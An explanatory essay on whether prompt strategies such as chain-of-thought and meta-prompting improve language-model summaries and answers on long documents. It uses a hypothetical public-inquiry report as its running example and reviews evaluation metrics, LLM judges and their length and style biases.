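# Does prompt strategy change the quality of language model output on long documents? Meta-prompting and chain-of-thought compared

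## What changes when only the prompt changes

A prompt is the text a person gives a large language model, and a prompt strategy is a general way of writing one. The person can ask for the result directly, ask the model to write out intermediate steps first (chain-of-thought), or have a model write or organise the instructions (meta-prompting, a name shared by several methods). Does the choice of strategy improve the output when the task involves a long document?

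For example, an official might have to brief a minister on a 60,000-token public inquiry report about a hospital where patients were harmed over several years. The official wants a language model to summarize the report in 300 words and answer specific questions, such as when the hospital's managers first received a written warning. The report and the model are fixed, so the official can change only the instruction.

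### Tokens, context windows and settings

Language models process text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, puts a token at about 3.5 English characters in its *Glossary*. At that rate, the 60,000-token inquiry report has about 210,000 characters, or about 35,000 words at six characters per word, including the space. Different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. In *Claude Opus 4.7*, its announcement of that model, Anthropic warned that the same input could come to 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, measured a 30-page, text-heavy PDF at 60,934 tokens with Opus 4.7 and 56,482 with its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Two experiments on "60,000-token documents" may therefore use documents of somewhat different lengths.

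The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can work with at once. The document, the instruction, any earlier conversation and the model's own output all count towards it, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Anthropic's current flagship models have a window of a million tokens, which Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* compares to three copies of *Moby-Dick*. OpenAI lists 1,050,000 for *GPT-6 Astra*. The inquiry report fills about six percent of such a window, so the official can paste in all of it, but Anthropic also notes that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows.

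In the broad sense, the prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write, including the inquiry report. It may also include a system prompt, which a University of Virginia glossary describes as a hidden prompt that sets rules such as tone or role for the whole conversation. If the official uses a chat product, its makers have probably written a system prompt, and it affects the summary along with whatever the official types.

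*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes the field's definitions as conflicting and poorly understood, and includes "prompt" among the poorly understood ones. The most important distinction for judging experiments is between a strategy and a wording. A strategy such as chain-of-thought can be worded in many ways, and a wording is one particular text that carries it out. For example, "Summarise this report in 300 words" is one wording of the plain prompt, a brief instruction to do the task with no request for intermediate steps.

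That instruction is also zero-shot, meaning it has no worked examples. A few-shot prompt puts some examples before the task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, used the terms this way and allowed as many examples as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. The examples change only the text that the model continues, not the model's parameters. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt lists a few English words with their French equivalents and ends on "cheese", and the model should respond with *fromage*. With long documents, few-shot prompts become very long. A worked example for the official's task would be another inquiry report and a good summary of it, so ten examples would take up about 600,000 tokens and a hundred about six million.

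Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is, with low values keeping it to the most probable phrasing. Anthropic cautions that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero. The official who runs the plain prompt twice should therefore expect two different summaries, and one may well be better for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Some current models no longer let developers adjust the temperature, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave it out of their requests.

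A reasoning model is trained to produce intermediate reasoning without being asked. OpenAI says this reasoning can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Its API does not show these tokens, but they take up room in the context window and OpenAI charges for them as output. A reasoning budget is a setting that limits or guides how much the model reasons. OpenAI calls its version "reasoning effort", with levels from "none" to "max". Few models accept the full range, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none".

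Prompt wording may not switch off reasoning either. An instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually worked on Claude Fable 5.1, but in Anthropic's testing it did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. Such a model may produce thousands of tokens of intermediate steps even when given a plain prompt that doesn't ask for them.

### The effect of a prompt strategy

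The effect of a prompt strategy is the difference in output quality between that strategy and another, while the model, the documents and the settings stay the same. In symbols, for strategies A and B:

effect of A against B = Q(A, M, D, S) − Q(B, M, D, S)

M is the model, D is the set of documents with their tasks, and S is the settings, including the temperature, the reasoning budget and any limit on output length. Q is the average quality of the outputs across documents and repeated runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inquiry made twenty main findings, and that summaries include an average of eleven with strategy A and nine with strategy B. If quality means the number of main findings in a summary, the effect of A compared with B is two findings for this report, model and settings.

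Under this definition, "chain-of-thought helps" is incomplete until someone names the strategy it is being compared with. A few-shot prompt is much harder to improve on than a careless one-line request. The effect also depends on the model. Anthropic told users of Claude Opus 4.7 to adjust their prompts because the model follows instructions literally, where earlier models had interpreted them loosely or skipped parts. If the official gives two models the same prompt, "list every finding, then summarise", an older one might list only the main findings and a newer one might list all two hundred.

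A person can change a setting without noticing. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default and Claude Fable 5.2 at high, so according to Anthropic, a request that omits the setting runs one level higher after a switch from Opus to Fable. Someone who changes the prompt and the model together would then also change the effort level. Even a setting that stays fixed can favour one prompt. An output limit that leaves plenty of room for a direct summary may cut off the response to a prompt that asks for notes first, and the comparison then measures the effect of the limit. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out with its reasoning models.

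A strategy can be worded in many ways, so an experiment that tries one wording of each strategy compares only two specific prompts. To compare the strategies themselves, the experiment must also average Q over several wordings of each.

### Information, computation and format

Suppose the official replaces the plain prompt with a longer one and gets a better summary. The improvement could have several causes, which call for different conclusions.

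The longer prompt may have contained more information about what the official wants. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as "the omission of essential requirements in a prompt", which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. "Summarise this report in 300 words" is underspecified in this sense, because a chronology of events, a list of recommendations or an account of who was at fault would all satisfy it. The official could remove most of this freedom by adding two sentences: "The reader is a minister who must answer questions in parliament tomorrow. Cover the causes, who knew about them and when, and what the inquiry asks the government to do." A junior civil servant given the same two sentences would also write a better summary, so an improvement here would show that the first request left out something the official cared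 about, but would not be evidence for any special prompting technique.

Another change keeps the request the same but has the model do more work before it writes the final text. The prompt might say, "First go through the report chapter by chapter and note the main findings. Then write the summary." The model produces its output token by token, so more tokens mean more computation. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* explains part of what reasoning models do this way. Each new token also becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next one, so when it starts the summary, the context window holds a page or two of notes as well as the 60,000 tokens of source.

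Other methods also add computation. Conductor meta-prompting spreads the work over several model calls. Raschka describes self-consistency, which often means running the same query several times and taking the majority answer. That suits the question about the date of the first warning, where five runs can agree, but it is less clear what a majority would be among five summaries, since no two will match. If the official's summary improved because of extra computation, a higher reasoning budget with the plain prompt might have had the same effect.

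Of the things a prompt can change, output format is the most likely to produce an apparent effect where there is no real one. A model asked when the managers first received a written warning may respond with a paragraph that contains the right date. If the prompt adds "give the date and nothing else", it responds with only the date. The model found the same fact both times, but a program that scores answers by comparing them with the string "14 March 2019" will mark the paragraph wrong and the bare date right. *Reproducibility Begins Before the First Prompt Is Run*, from the newsletter tairc, notes that a small change of instruction can alter, among other things, whether the scoring program recognises the answer.

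The categories overlap, because a format instruction can also be information about what the user wants. Yang and colleagues sort requirements into content, style and format, and the official's 300-word limit is a format requirement. Format is still worth separating because it can change a score without changing how well the model understands the document. Format can also interfere with computation. If a model doesn't reason unprompted, "The date and nothing else" leaves it no room to write down steps. This is harmless if the date is in the text, but may not be if the model has to work it out.

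Most real prompts change several of these at once. The instruction to go through the report chapter by chapter requires more computation, but it also tells the model that every chapter matters and that findings matter more than, say, the inquiry's account of its own procedures. It also changes the format, because the output now begins with notes and will run well past 300 words unless someone removes them before scoring. A worked example of an earlier inquiry and its summary also combines several changes, since it shows the model the length, the tone and the sort of thing to leave out.

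To isolate the effect of the computation, the official would have to give the plain prompt the same information ("Summarise this report in 300 words, covering the main findings of every chapter") and score only the final summary in both cases. Any remaining difference would be much better evidence that writing the notes had helped. Without these controls, an experiment can show that one prompt beats another but not why, so it gives little guidance to someone writing a prompt for a different document.

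### Summarising, answering and extracting

The official's requests also differ in kind. Extraction means finding something in the document and copying it, such as the date of the first written warning. Question answering means finding several things and combining them. "How long did the managers have the warning before they told the regulator?" requires finding two dates, perhaps in different chapters, and subtracting one from the other. Many requests phrased as questions are really extraction. Summarisation means selecting and compressing. A 300-word summary of a 35,000-word document has to leave out nearly everything, and reasonable people will disagree about what should stay.

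*Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (2024) sorts such tasks more generally, by scope and dispersion. Scope is how much information from the document the task requires, and dispersion is how hard that information is to find. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper on legal search, restates this scheme and breaks dispersion into three parts: the relevant information may be scattered among irrelevant material, it may make sense only alongside other passages, or it may appear in just one place. The date of the warning could be difficult in all three ways if the document contains several hundred dates and gives this one only in a single footnote, as "the following Tuesday". The scope is still tiny, because the official needs one date. *CRAwLeR*'s own task is similar, because the goal is to find a single passage of law, even if the cross-references leading to it are complicated.

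A summary of the whole inquiry combines large scope with high dispersion. *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* reviewed existing evaluations and identified that combination as the most challenging and under-explored. If research on prompts relied on the same evaluations, it will have tested finding facts in long documents more than summarising them.

There is good reason to doubt that a strategy that works for one task will work for the rest, because the same instruction has a different effect on each. Consider "first quote the passages that bear on the task, then respond". When the task is to find the date of the warning, the quotation practically is the answer, and the model only has to copy it out. When the task is to work out how long the managers waited before telling the regulator, the quotations supply both dates, but the model still has to subtract. When the task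 is to write a summary, most of the work is deciding which passages bear on it, and the instruction doesn't help with that. It might even make the summary worse. Suppose the inquiry's most important lesson is that each year's managers repeated the mistakes of the last, and no single passage states it. A model that builds its summary from a dozen quotations could get every one of them right and leave the lesson out.

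## What counts as a better summary or answer

The measured effect of a prompt strategy depends on how the experimenter defines quality. In the invented example of eleven main findings against nine, the score was only the number of findings a summary included, so a summary that included all twenty but got half of them wrong would receive full marks.

### Four qualities that can conflict

Researchers commonly score four qualities of a summary separately. Coverage, also called completeness or informativeness in some studies, is how much of the important content the summary includes. Faithfulness is how well the source document supports the summary's claims. Coherence is how well the sentences fit together, and conciseness is how free the text is of repetition and unimportant detail.

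Suppose the inquiry report contains this passage:

> In March 2019 a ward sister wrote to the hospital's managers that night shifts were short of nurses. The managers ordered a review. They told the regulator about the shortage in November. Two patients died on night shifts in between, but the inquiry could not establish whether the shortage had contributed.

Here are two summaries of it:

- **A:** Managers received a written warning about night staffing in March 2019 but told the regulator only in November.
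- **B:** Managers received a written warning about night staffing in March 2019 but told the regulator only in November, after the shortage had killed two patients.

Summary B has better coverage, because a minister needs to know about the deaths. But it is less faithful, because the inquiry did not find that the shortage killed anyone. The official could fix this by ending with "after two patients had died on night shifts, though the inquiry could not establish whether the shortage contributed". The summary would then be faithful and fuller than A, but it would be 36 words long instead of A's 18. With a limit of 300 words for the whole report, the official would have to leave out another finding.

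In practice, too, a summary can be better on one quality and worse on another. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material ranging from news to EU legislation and Chinese web novels. On scales of 1 to 5, human raters scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but scored GPT-5.4 and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. A rater who gives only one overall verdict has to weigh these qualities against each other without showing how, and may let smooth writing make up for missing content.

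Answers to specific questions are usually easier to score than summaries, because most such questions have a right answer. The official can check "eight months" against the two dates. Coverage still matters when the question asks for a list, since an answer that names three of the five managers who saw the warning is faithful but incomplete. An answer can also be correct without coming from the document. If newspapers covered the inquiry widely, a model may produce the date from its training data, so a test on famous documents would overstate how well any prompt helps the model use the text.

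### Comparison with a reference summary

The oldest automatic measures compare the output with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE counts the words or word sequences the two share. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both.

Take the reference "Managers ignored a written warning about staffing" and the output "Managers received a written warning". They share four words: "managers", "a", "written" and "warning". Precision is the shared words as a fraction of the output, and recall is the shared words as a fraction of the reference. F1 combines them:

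precision = 4/5 = 0.80

recall = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.57 / (0.80 + 0.57) ≈ 0.67

The output "Managers ignored a written warning about parking" scores 0.86 because six of its seven words are in the reference, even though it gets the subject of the warning wrong. "Bosses disregarded a nurse's letter on understaffing" is a fair paraphrase, but it scores 0.14 because it shares only the word "a" with the reference.

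BERTScore handles the paraphrase better. A language model turns each token of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. The program then matches each token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. "Bosses" can therefore match "managers". However, "March" and "May" also have similar vectors, so a wrong date may lower the score only slightly.

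The scores also tend to be close together. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested a plain prompt and eight other prompt strategies on GPT-4.1, along with three reasoning models. They used 100 documents from each of eight datasets, with average document lengths ranging from 101 tokens for chat dialogues to 6,514 for scientific papers. Without worked examples in the prompt, all twelve set-ups had average BERTScores between 82.5 and 86.2 out of 100. It is hard to say what a one-point difference would mean to a reader.

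Both measures also depend on the reference writer's choices, so a model's summary could be as good as the reference but score poorly because it barely resembles it. This problem probably gets worse as summaries get longer, because the writer has more choices to make. *SMART* (2022), which proposes a sentence-based alternative, found that other metrics improved relative to ROUGE at matching human judgements as summaries grew longer than 43 tokens. The official's 300-word summary would be well over that length.

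### Checking the output against the source

Faithfulness measures compare the summary with the source document rather than with a reference summary. SummaC uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one piece of text implies another. Its simplest version scores each summary sentence against every source sentence, keeps the highest score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. AlignScore compares each summary sentence with larger chunks of the source, using a model trained on several related tasks to judge whether one text supports another.

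These methods work best when the evidence for a sentence is in one place. "The managers waited eight months to tell the regulator" is true, but no single sentence of the passage implies it, so SummaC may give it a low score. AlignScore can use both dates if they fall in the same chunk, but not if they are in different chapters. Neither method penalises omissions, so leaving out the deaths does not lower summary A's score.

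Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six of these metrics on science fiction stories, human rights judgments and sets of computer science papers. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar source sentences and scored the summary sentence against them. On the judgments, the average AlignScore for the same summaries rose from 0.36 with only the retrieved sentences to 0.64 with two neighbouring sentences added on either side. A simple version of SummaC rose only from 0.36 to 0.39.

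Mujahid and colleagues also had GPT-4o paraphrase the summaries, aiming to preserve their meaning. AlignScore ratings fell sharply for the paraphrased summaries of the judgments. Another entailment model, rather than people, checked the paraphrases, so some of the drop may reflect errors introduced by the paraphrasing. Still, a prompt that makes a model copy the source's wording could easily score higher for faithfulness than one that produces an equally accurate paraphrase.

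Two faithfulness metrics can rank the same summaries in opposite ways. One of the strategies in Yuan and Zhang has the model extract key sentences and then summarise them. On scientific papers, its summaries scored 46 out of 100 on SummaC, against 24 to 27 for four other set-ups: GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 with each of two other strategies, and GPT-5. On AlignScore, they scored 12, against 53 to 56 for the same four. The size of this disagreement needs confirming because the study's tables probably contain an error. Chain-of-thought has identical faithfulness scores, to two decimal places, with and without worked examples on all eight datasets.

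A finer method is to break the summary into individual claims and check each one. Summary B makes about six: managers received a written warning, it concerned night staffing, it came in March 2019, they told the regulator in November, two patients died, and the shortage killed them. The passage supports five, so B scores 0.83. The official can then see which claim to fix. But the false claim about the deaths counts no more than a wrong month would, and summary A scores a perfect 1.0 because the passage supports all four of its claims.

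The result also depends on what counts as evidence. Liu and colleagues ran four claim-checking methods with both the source document and web pages as evidence, and again with the source alone. With the source alone, human summaries still scored higher than the model average on four of the five datasets. They scored lower on SciNews, which pairs research papers with news articles about them, at 0.69 against 0.74. Science journalists add background that is true but not in the paper, and web pages can confirm it. GPT-5.4 did the extraction and checking in all four methods and had also written some of the summaries, so the scores may be biased towards its own summaries.

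For the official, the source alone is the right standard. A sentence about national nurse shortages might be true, but the minister would be wrong to tell parliament that the inquiry had found it.

### LLM judges and human ratings

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or ranks outputs. It can assess all four qualities without a reference and costs much less than a panel of readers. In G-Eval, a widely used version, a GPT model receives a description of the quality and returns a score.

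Yuan and Zhang compared G-Eval with human ratings of five of their set-ups. Two PhD students independently scored the summaries from 1 to 5, and the study averaged their scores.

| Set-up | Faithfulness: humans | Faithfulness: G-Eval | Completeness: humans | Completeness: G-Eval | Conciseness: humans | Conciseness: G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 4.22 | 4.97 | 3.82 | 4.93 | 4.03 | 4.57 |
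| GPT-4.1, best of three drafts | 4.27 | 4.99 | 3.72 | 4.93 | 4.20 | 4.69 |
| GPT-4.1, summarise parts, then combine | 4.22 | 4.98 | 3.83 | 4.95 | 3.77 | 4.07 |
| GPT-4.1, extract, then summarise | 3.98 | 4.99 | 2.77 | 4.68 | 4.42 | 4.85 |
| GPT-5, plain prompt | 4.42 | 4.96 | 4.48 | 4.83 | 3.17 | 4.40 |

G-Eval gave all five between 4.96 and 4.99 for faithfulness, while the humans gave 3.98 to 4.42. In the students' rubric, a 5 means no factual errors and a 4 allows minor imprecision. G-Eval therefore rated summaries as nearly error-free when people found small mistakes in them. It also narrowly ranked GPT-5 last, while the humans ranked it first.

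The G-Eval figures average eight datasets and the human ones only three (scientific papers, scientific tables and how-to articles), so they aren't strictly comparable. But restricting G-Eval to those three changes little, as its faithfulness scores still range only from 4.97 to 4.99. With only two raters, the gap between 4.22 and 4.27 probably means nothing, though the gap between 3.98 and 4.42 is harder to dismiss.

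G-Eval did better on conciseness. It gave higher scores than the students did, but it ranked the same three set-ups highest, in the same order. Conciseness is much easier to judge because a reader can spot padding without consulting the source, whereas finding an unsupported claim requires comparing every sentence with the document.

Liu and colleagues had more success using models as judges. Their five models ranked six summaries of each document side by side, one written by a human and one by each model. For every pair of summaries, the researchers then checked whether the judge preferred the same one as the majority of human raters, which would happen half the time by chance.

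| Quality | Agreement with human majority, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | 79–84% |
| Faithfulness | 73–83% |
| Coherence | 72–78% |
| Conciseness | 72–78% |

The newer models may have helped, and so may the side-by-side format, since a judge that must rank six summaries cannot give them all 4.98. The task was probably also easier than comparing prompts, because a third of the pairs compared a human summary with a model's, and those can differ greatly in style and content. Two summaries by the same model under different prompts are likely to be more alike, so agreement on them could well be lower.

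Human ratings are the usual standard for all of these measures, but they take care to produce. Liu and colleagues tested 787 candidate raters against subject experts' scores and kept only 167. Three of those raters scored each set of summaries. For the official's task, every rater would have to read 35,000 words first, and a rater who skims will miss the same unsupported claims that an LLM judge misses.

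### Winning on length or style

A prompt strategy can raise a score just by changing the output's length. If a user asks for notes on every chapter before the summary, the summary may come out longer, and judges tend to prefer longer summaries.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four LLM judges compare the summaries in pairs. When a judge picked a winner, it picked the longer summary about 74% of the time, although the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. After the researchers made the models revise until nearly all the summaries were within 10% of a target length, the longer summary won 57% of the time.

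Some of that 74% may not be bias, because fourteen extra words can hold another finding, and a reader who wants coverage would be right to prefer the longer text. Either way, the comparison no longer tests the prompt strategy alone, because the official could have got the extra words by asking for them. Asking for the same length in both prompts may not make the outputs equally long. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, first drafts came within 10% of the requested length 60% of the time for the model that followed length requests most closely and 7% of the time for the one that followed them least closely.

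People also tend to rate longer summaries higher. In a small study by Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, raters scored summaries made of an article's opening sentences. As the maximum length rose from 50 to 110 words, the average informativeness score rose from 4.13 to 5.22 out of 7. Verbosity scores hardly changed, so the raters barely penalised the extra length.

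Judges can also favour a style. A judge that prefers its own model's writing shows self-preference, which Liu and colleagues measured by calculating scores with and without each model's ratings of its own summaries. Without these self-ratings, human summaries scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4's on coherence (by 0.02 points) and conciseness (by 0.09), and higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's on coherence (by 0.06). With self-ratings included, the models led by 0.13, 0.01 and 0.02 respectively. Human summaries still scored higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, but by smaller margins.

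These shifts look small because each model's rating of its own summaries was only one of the five averaged. The averages imply that GPT-5.4 scored its own summaries about 0.7 points above the human ones for coherence, and that Claude Opus 4.6 did much the same for faithfulness, where the other four judges rated the human summaries about half a point higher. Many experiments use a single judge, so they have no other ratings to dilute such a preference.

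The evidence on self-preference is mixed, however. Zarei and colleagues found no overall sign of it in the one model in their experiment that both wrote and judged summaries. A broader preference for machine-written text may be part of the explanation. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested nine small models as judges on summaries of about 100 words. The judges rarely chose the human summary over a machine's, even one written by a different and much smaller model. Most preferred the machine's summary more strongly when it shared fewer words with the human one.

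When one model writes both outputs, self-preference should raise both scores and largely cancel out. It may not cancel if one strategy produces text closer to what the judge tends to score highly. The "best of three drafts" strategy in Yuan and Zhang uses an LLM judge to pick the winning draft. If another LLM judge then scores that draft, a preference the two judges share may affect both the selection and the score.

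Reference-based scores have a different length problem, because they depend on how long the reference is. Sun and colleagues measured this on news articles with a system that picks sentences at random. Its ROUGE-1 F1 rose from 0.245 at an average of 43 words to 0.296 at 85 words, although its method of choosing had not improved. For all four systems they tested, scores rose steeply with length and fell gradually beyond about 100 words. To correct for this, they divided each system's score by the random system's score at the same length, which reversed some rankings. Copying the first three sentences of an article had scored higher than a trained model that wrote shorter summaries, but the trained model scored higher after the correction.

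A prompt can therefore raise ROUGE scores by bringing the output's length closer to the reference's. Matching the reference's style can also raise them. If the references are scientific abstracts, an instruction to write like an abstract will probably increase the shared vocabulary even if the model selects the same findings.

The scientific papers in Yuan and Zhang show how misleading ROUGE can be. The references were the papers' own abstracts, which averaged about 3% of the papers' length. GPT-5's summaries were about 11%, and those made by extracting sentences first were about 4%. The extraction summaries scored higher on ROUGE, 22.7 to 16.8. But the students, who compared the summaries with the papers, rated GPT-5's higher for completeness (4.50 to 2.60) and faithfulness (4.50 to 3.70). They preferred the extraction summaries only for conciseness.

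## Chain-of-thought: how it works and which tasks it helps

A user can get a chain of thought by showing the model worked examples with intermediate steps, or by asking for the steps. Researchers introduced both methods in 2022 and tested them mainly on short arithmetic and logic problems. Whether the gains carry over to a 60,000-token report depends on why the steps help.

### Two ways to get the steps

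Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added a short solution between each sample question and its answer in a few-shot prompt. In one sample question, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The ordinary few-shot prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11.

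The prompt ends with a new question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After the ordinary example, the model answered 27. After the worked example, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, eight worked examples raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%.

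Chain-of-thought prompting had limits from the start. On single-step problems, it improved results very little or made them worse. It also helped only models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more, because smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with ordinary examples. That size limit has since fallen as developers train models to write out steps, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

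Worked examples take effort to write. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could replace them. Their method calls the model twice. The first call contains the question and that sentence, and the model responds with its steps. The second call repeats all of this text and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes with a number.

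With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, this sentence raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. Using eight worked examples instead gave higher accuracy, 48.7% on GSM8K and 93.0% on MultiArith. The exact wording also mattered, since "Let's think" alone reached only 57.5% on MultiArith.

Kojima and colleagues found no real gain from chain-of-thought on questions that needed common sense rather than calculation. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, accuracy fell from 68.8% with a plain prompt to 64.6% with chain-of-thought. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require combining several everyday facts, the plain prompt scored 54.3% and chain-of-thought 52.3% when the phrase asking for the final answer was "The answer is". With the original phrase, the scores were 12.7% and 54.8%, so the apparent gain of 42 points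 came from how the plain prompt had asked for the answer.

### Why writing the steps helps

A model that has to answer immediately must do all the computation before the first token of its answer. If it writes steps first, it can store partial results in the text and use them later, because each token becomes input for the tokens after it.

Suppose the official asks how many understaffed night shifts there were in the full months between the written warning in March 2019 and the managers' letter to the regulator in November. An appendix to the inquiry report gives 12 for April, then 9, 14, 11, 16, 13 and 15 for the months to October. A model that gives only the number has to add up all seven figures internally. With chain-of-thought, it might write:

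> April: 12. May: 12 + 9 = 21. June: 21 + 14 = 35. July: 35 + 11 = 46. August: 46 + 16 = 62. September: 62 + 13 = 75. October: 75 + 15 = 90. The answer is 90.

Each step now takes one addition. When the model reaches August, the total so far is already in the context window, so it only has to add 16 to 46. Mistakes also carry forward. If the model writes 36 for June and makes no other error, it will end on 91, but a reader who checks the steps can see where it went wrong.

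The extra tokens might also help just by giving the model more computation, whatever they contain. Wei and colleagues tested this by having models write a row of dots before answering, with the row matching the length of the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy on GSM8K was about the same as with ordinary examples, both in this test and when the models wrote their reasoning after the answer. Writing only an equation before the answer helped little on GSM8K, though it did help on problems of one or two steps.

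In these tests, the steps helped only when they contained useful content and came before the answer. If the official asks the model to summarize first and then explain how it chose the findings, the explanation comes too late to improve the summary.

Reasoning in steps also can't make up for a misreading. Wei and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from LaMDA, another Google model. In 46% of them, the reasoning was nearly right apart from a slip such as a calculation error or one missing step. The other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence. A model that mistakes the appendix's figures for the number of absent nurses could add them correctly and still give the official a wrong answer.

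### Where the gains were in 2024

By 2024, researchers were using chain-of-thought for many tasks that involve no calculation. Sprague, Yin and colleagues checked whether it helped with those tasks in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024). They searched the papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total.

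| Type of task | Average effect of chain-of-thought |
|---|---|
| Symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking a coin through several flips | +14.2 points |
| Mathematics | +12.3 points |
| Logic | +6.9 points |
| All other categories together | 56.8 with it, 56.1 without |

Sprague and colleagues did not count the 0.7-point difference in the last row as a success for chain-of-thought, because writing out steps uses more computation. A fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

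They also ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Chain-of-thought made little or no difference on most tests of common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, showed a gain, but as much as 95% of it came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

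To find out what the steps contributed, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. For maths and logic problems, they had models first write a formal plan, such as a short Python program. The models then either gave an answer straight from the plan or worked through it step by step. Working through the plan usually accounted for most of the gain over answering directly without a plan. Ordinary software that ran the plan usually did better than the model. Sprague and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought helps when the steps need "a substantial amount of tracing and computation".

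Two of their datasets are closer to the official's tasks. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several paragraphs, much as the official's question about the managers' delay requires two dates. Chain-of-thought brought no overall improvement. HotpotQA, a similar benchmark, gives the model ten Wikipedia passages with each question. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports a median gain of 0.7 points on HotpotQA, so newer models seem to follow the same pattern. However, both benchmarks use much less text than an inquiry report.

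The other dataset, BiGGen Bench, asks for free-form responses, so it is the closest of the 20 to summarisation. Sprague and colleagues asked each model to plan its response before writing it, then gave only the response to an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which scored it from 1 to 5. Planning slightly raised the share of responses that scored 4 or more. This is weak evidence that planning does little for long-form writing, because an improvement from 4 to 5 would not have changed that share, and LLM judges often give high scores to summaries in which people find faults.

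### Is summarising a kind of derivation?

These results give a reason to expect chain-of-thought to do little for summaries. Writing out steps helps when the model has to derive something the text doesn't state, such as the total of 90 shifts, and keep track of partial results along the way. A faithful summary adds nothing to the document, so the model only has to choose what to keep and shorten it, which should produce few partial results to write down.

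The premise about when steps help has good support, at least on short tasks, but the premise that summarising involves no derivation is much weaker. Suppose chapter 2 of the inquiry report dates the first written warning to March 2019. Chapter 7 reproduces a January email from a consultant warning a manager about the same shortage, and in chapter 11 the inquiry accepts that the manager never opened it. An accurate summary might say that a consultant sent a warning in January but that managers first read one in March. No chapter contains that sentence, so the model has to connect all three passages to the same shortage and work out how they fit together.

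Choosing what to include in a summary can also take several steps. If the report makes two hundred findings and the summary has room for ten, whether a finding belongs depends on the other 199. The model could list candidate findings, like the running total in the night-shift example, and then compare them without searching the whole report again. Even a short claim such as "most wards broke the staffing rules" requires the model to count the wards if the inquiry doesn't give a figure.

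How much derivation a summary needs therefore depends on the document. A news article often puts its main points in the first few sentences, and a model can largely copy them. An inquiry report may spread them over twenty chapters that partly conflict. If chain-of-thought helps with summaries at all, it should help more with documents like the inquiry report, and the benefit might not show up in experiments on short news articles.

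But writing out the steps of a multi-step task does not always help. Chain-of-thought did not help on MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the benefit is small when each step is easy, and a capable model may reconcile the three chapters without writing out the steps. Adding seven numbers that way is probably harder for it than noticing that two passages describe the same warning.

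Notes can also make a summary worse. If the model writes mainly from its notes, a finding missing from the notes is likely to be missing from the summary too. This may be why human raters in Yuan and Zhang's experiment found summaries based on extracted sentences less complete than those from the plain prompt.

Long reasoning may cause problems of its own. In the Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), William Tong and Ege Çakar describe testing models on a dataset of more than 23 million logic statements. Written reasoning helped when the problems were varied and each took only a few steps. When the problems were alike and needed long chains of steps, models that answered directly did up to 50 percentage points better. Tong and Çakar theorise that long reasoning dilutes the information the model needs. Notes on a 35,000-word report could have the same drawback, but summarising is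 so unlike proving logic statements that the result is only a reason for caution.

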